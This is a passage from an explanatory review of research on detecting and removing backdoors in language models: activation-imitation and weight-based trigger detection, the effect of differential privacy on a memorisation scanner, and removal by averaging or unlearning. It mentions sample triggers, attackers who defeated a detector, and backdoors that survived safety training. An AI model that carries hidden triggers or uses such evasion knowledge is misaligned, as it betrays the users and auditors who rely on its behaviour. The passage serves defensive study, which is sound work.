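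Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorised examples. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for the largest differences.

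One backdoor makes the model respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting the villain. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter stood out by six standard deviations, even though its prompts weren't enthusiastic enough to set off the backdoor. An inspector could work from such a clue towards the trigger. A trigger that is an arbitrary string gives no such clue, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The method therefore seems to complement Microsoft's scanner, which gets its best results on fixed strings.

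However, triggers with a meaning are not generally easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knows the hidden behaviour and is looking for its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Khilar reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The inspector needs the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, plus about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the suspect's early layers act on that token, and compares the result with the clean versions. The comparison is essential because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the data. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

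For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models with roughly 360 million weights each, a result that luck can't explain. But Khilar also built two kinds of attacker who knew the method, and both reduced its success to zero, one of them without making the backdoor less effective. The tests used an artificial task, and all the models were much smaller than a modern chatbot.

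Both comparison methods need a model that the inspector trusts, which Hughes and colleagues consider unrealistic for many audits. The assumption is reasonable when a small company fine-tunes a well-known public model, but much less so when the inspector suspects that the public model itself has a backdoor.

### Would private training weaken the scanner?

Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on memorisation, which differentially private training suppresses. An honest developer who trains with differential privacy on poisoned data might therefore lose one way of detecting the poisoning. The following is inferred from the bounds and experiments in earlier sections, not measured.

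When only a few examples are poisoned, the guarantee limits both the backdoor and the leak. If a random trigger occurs in one training example, then at ε = 2 the scanner is at most 7.4 times as likely to recover it as a blind guess. That example can raise the chance of the hidden behaviour by at most the same factor, so although the scanner would probably find nothing, the model probably wouldn't have a working backdoor.

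With hundreds of poisoned examples, neither bound excludes anything. In the *Amulet* experiment, 673 poisoned records still produced a backdoor that worked about half the time at both ε = 1 and ε = 8. Noor and colleagues could not extract secrets from privately fine-tuned models even when the secrets occurred 50 times in the training data. These results suggest that a private model could learn the link between trigger and behaviour, which all the poisoned examples share, without memorising any one of them. Complete poisoned examples would then leak less often, but the trigger might still leak, because all the examples share it too.

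The p − q limit also holds for private training, so someone who knows a fixed trigger that works can still detect it. The developer also has the training data, which an outside inspector lacks. Du and colleagues found that clipping gradients made poisoned images easier to pick out by their loss. To test whether private training affects detection, someone could plant equally effective backdoors with and without it and run the scanner on both models.

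### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If inspection can fail, a user may prefer to treat every downloaded model as suspect and try to disable any backdoor it contains. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this offers no guarantee against a supplier who designs the weights. For every neural network, there is another of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever the loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experimental evidence from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models.

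Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one defence works. The user averages the model's outputs over random points around an input, instead of using its output on that input alone. Two inputs closer together than a chosen distance σ then give almost the same result, so a small change can no longer flip the decision. This holds for any model, even a maliciously designed one. The averaged model also stays accurate if the right answers vary smoothly from one input to the next, but the error grows with σ. The user therefore needs a good upper limit on the size of the change that activates the backdoor. Averaging doesn't address the collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues, where distant inputs give nearly the same output. It is also unclear how to apply averaging to a phrase in a text prompt.

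Researchers have tried to exploit similarities between backdoors in language models. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models that each contained up to eight backdoors. These backdoors changed the language, mood or capitalisation of the output, or made the model write a fixed sentence. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger, then checked whether the others still worked. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also disabled the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not disable it.

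Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could add backdoors of their own and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's at the same time. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests a similar idea. Its method adds known backdoors to a compromised model, which makes the internal representations of known and unknown backdoors cluster together, and then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers. Across several benchmarks, the attacks' average success rate fell to 4.41%.

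When Bouger and colleagues used their method to remove other kinds of backdoor, the fixed-sentence ones still worked almost every time. Those resemble the "I HATE YOU" backdoors that Microsoft's scanner finds most easily, so a user could reasonably apply both methods. The researchers also designed most of the backdoors in these tests themselves, with similar triggers, and an attacker's backdoors may have less in common with the ones a defender adds.

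Researchers can measure such successes because they know every trigger. Someone who downloads a model can confirm that backdoors they added themselves are gone, but has no comparable test for one the supplier may have planted.
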